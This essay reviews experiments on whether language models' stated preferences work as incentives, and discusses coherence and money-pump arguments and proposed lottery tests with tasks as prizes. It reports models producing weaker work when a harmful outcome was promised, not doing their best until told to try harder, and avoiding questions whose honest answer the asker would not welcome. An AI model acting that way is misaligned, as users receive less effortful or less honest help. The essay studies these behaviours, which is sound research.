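The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the instruction to try harder helped in 25 of them. Even at the top of its interval, the effect of utility was only 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the instruction. Just over half of the utility comparisons were ties, so the difference across all entries was even smaller.

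This isn't what we would expect from a model that maximises expected utility and prefers to avoid effort. The promised outcomes in each pair were 2.18 utility units apart on average. If extra effort raises the chance of winning by 27 percentage points, it adds about 0.59 units more expected utility (0.27 × 2.18) when the prize is the high-utility outcome than when it is the low-utility one. That difference should lead to extra work in at least some cases.

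The instruction to try harder helped, which suggests the models weren't already doing their best. This counts against the explanation that the two entries were equally good because effort has no downside for a model, so that it might do its best for any prize better than nothing. The high-utility entries also did no better than entries written for a fixed, generally good cause (funding for a children's hospital), although entries written under the instruction were easily better than those. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

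The models may also not have believed the promise, which is harder to rule out. The researchers note that the models did worse work when the same kind of prompt promised a harmful outcome, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The worse work does show that the models took the promised outcome into account. But developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, so a model could respond to the mention of one without believing in the sponsor.

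Disliked outcomes may also affect the models' behaviour more than liked ones. In the group of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the high-utility entry won 57.3% of the time. That result came from the political policies, apparently because the models wrote worse for policies they ranked low rather than better for those they ranked high. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty, which models may treat much like the harmful outcomes.

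The experiment gives strong evidence that these utilities don't work as incentives for better writing, but weaker evidence about which actions a model chooses. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, models' persistence depends on who receives the money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* itself cites a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's preferences may therefore affect what it recommends, refuses or gives up on without affecting how well it writes.

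### Choices that models have to carry out

Wang and colleagues gave 20 models from 10 providers choices with real consequences: each model had to do the task it picked. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as putting 40 or 80 words in alphabetical order. Some jobs were tedious and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. In two more experiments, the models chose which of two questions to answer, or which of two professional tasks to begin.

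When tedious and creative jobs called for the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models. A preference for shorter output can't explain this, because it would apply equally to the creative jobs. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome.

These choices were also more consistent in stronger models. When models chose between questions, the rate of preference cycles fell as a general capability index rose, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias towards one position. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25 across 13 models, which is compatible with no trend.

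So at least some of the coherence in the 2025 study also appears when a choice commits a model to doing something, which makes it harder to dismiss the forced choices as having no bearing on behaviour. But Wang and colleagues studied preferences between tasks, and a model could have those without having preferences about whether a stranger receives a kayak. Their experiments also contain no lotteries, so they don't test expected utility.

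### What coherence arguments add

Some writers on AI expect capable agents to maximise expected utility whatever today's experiments show, because anything else would be self-defeating. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. This leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have been better off refusing every trade. Her strategy is dominated, meaning another available strategy is better in some way she cares about and worse in none. This couldn't have happened if she had valued apples and oranges at a consistent rate.

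Critics say no theorem shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, though many people summarise the argument that way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the expected-utility formula to four axioms and doesn't concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

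The weak point is completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent prefers a kayak plus $10 to a kayak alone, but can't rank either against a horse. It might swap the kayak and $10 for the horse, and later swap the horse for the kayak alone, losing $10 for nothing. It can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule it keeps the horse, which is consistent with its preferences because it never preferred the kayak to the horse. If the agent's preferences contain no cycles and it knows which trades are coming, the rule prevents every loss of this kind. Yet no utility function represents its preferences, because they are incomplete.

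The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given money-pump arguments for completeness and the other three axioms, but his arguments for those three assume completeness. The critics therefore seem right that no theorem rules out a capable agent with incomplete preferences. The fruit example still gives a good reason to avoid trades that leave you with less of everything, but avoiding them is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility.

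A forced-choice test makes it hard to recognise an agent that can't compare two options. If it picks the kayak and the horse equally often, the Thurstonian fit assigns them equal utility. Adding $10 to the kayak would help distinguish this agent from an indifferent one. The indifferent agent should now lean towards the kayak, while the agent that can't compare the two may still choose either. The proposal to vary the price of GPT-4o's car works the same way.

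Even if the coherence argument succeeded completely, it wouldn't show that consistent answers reflect goals. According to Arbital, the argument only lets us describe an agent *as if* it had consistent values. For example, a hospital administrator might fund everything that saves a life for under $500,000 and reject everything that costs over $600,000 per life. If no project falls in between, these decisions fit both a price of $510,000 per life and one of $590,000, and the administrator may have no price in mind.

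The description also covers only the choices it fits. A program could look up a number for each outcome, average the numbers by probability for each lottery, and print the letter of the option with the higher number. Its expected utility loss would be zero, but it would never act to bring about any outcome.

The argument does give a reason to expect some kinds of consistency. If a model in training loses reward whenever it trades in circles, training should discourage this. But contradictory answers about kayaks and horses don't lower a model's reward unless they come from the same process that makes the decisions that affect its reward, and whether they do is an empirical question.

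### A lottery test with real consequences

Researchers could combine the lottery test with Wang and colleagues' design by using tasks as prizes. A model might choose between converting 40 temperatures for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of writing five crossword clues and a 50% chance of sorting 160 words. If it chose the lottery, a program would draw one of the two tasks and the model would have to do it. This needn't be expensive, since Wang and colleagues spent about $800 running all 20 models.

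The researchers would first measure risk utilities, giving the model's favourite task a utility of 1 and its least favourite a utility of 0. Suppose these tasks are writing the clues and sorting the words, and the model switches from the temperatures task to a lottery between them when the chance of writing the clues reaches 60%. The temperatures task then has a utility of 0.6. A new lottery with even chances of the temperatures task and the clues has an expected utility of 0.8, so it should be exactly as good as an 80% chance of the clues and a 20% chance of the sorting. The researchers would record this prediction before testing it, and repeat the test with other tasks and probabilities.

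Researchers should also ask the same questions hypothetically, without making the model do the task. If the switching points were the same, hypothetical questions would be a reasonable substitute, at least for preferences between tasks. If the model switched at 60% in one version and 80% in the other, a low loss on hypothetical lotteries would not reliably predict its actual choices.

Another version of the test could let the model work for better odds. Suppose each extra Roman numeral it converts raises its chance of writing clues instead of sorting words by one percentage point. Each conversion then raises its expected utility by 0.01 × (1 − 0) = 0.01. If the alternative to writing clues is converting temperatures, each numeral adds only 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004. A model that maximises expected utility and dislikes the extra work should stop converting numerals sooner in the second case.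 Unlike in the writing competition, the model actually receives the prize, and researchers can count conversions instead of asking judges to compare essays.

Tasks can't replace the outcomes in the 2025 study, because nobody can give a language model a horse or make interest rates rise. Small donations would come closer. Researchers could let a model choose between a sure $1 for one charity and a 50% chance of $1 for another, then pay the money. They would have to convince the model that the payments were real, perhaps by showing it receipts from earlier rounds.
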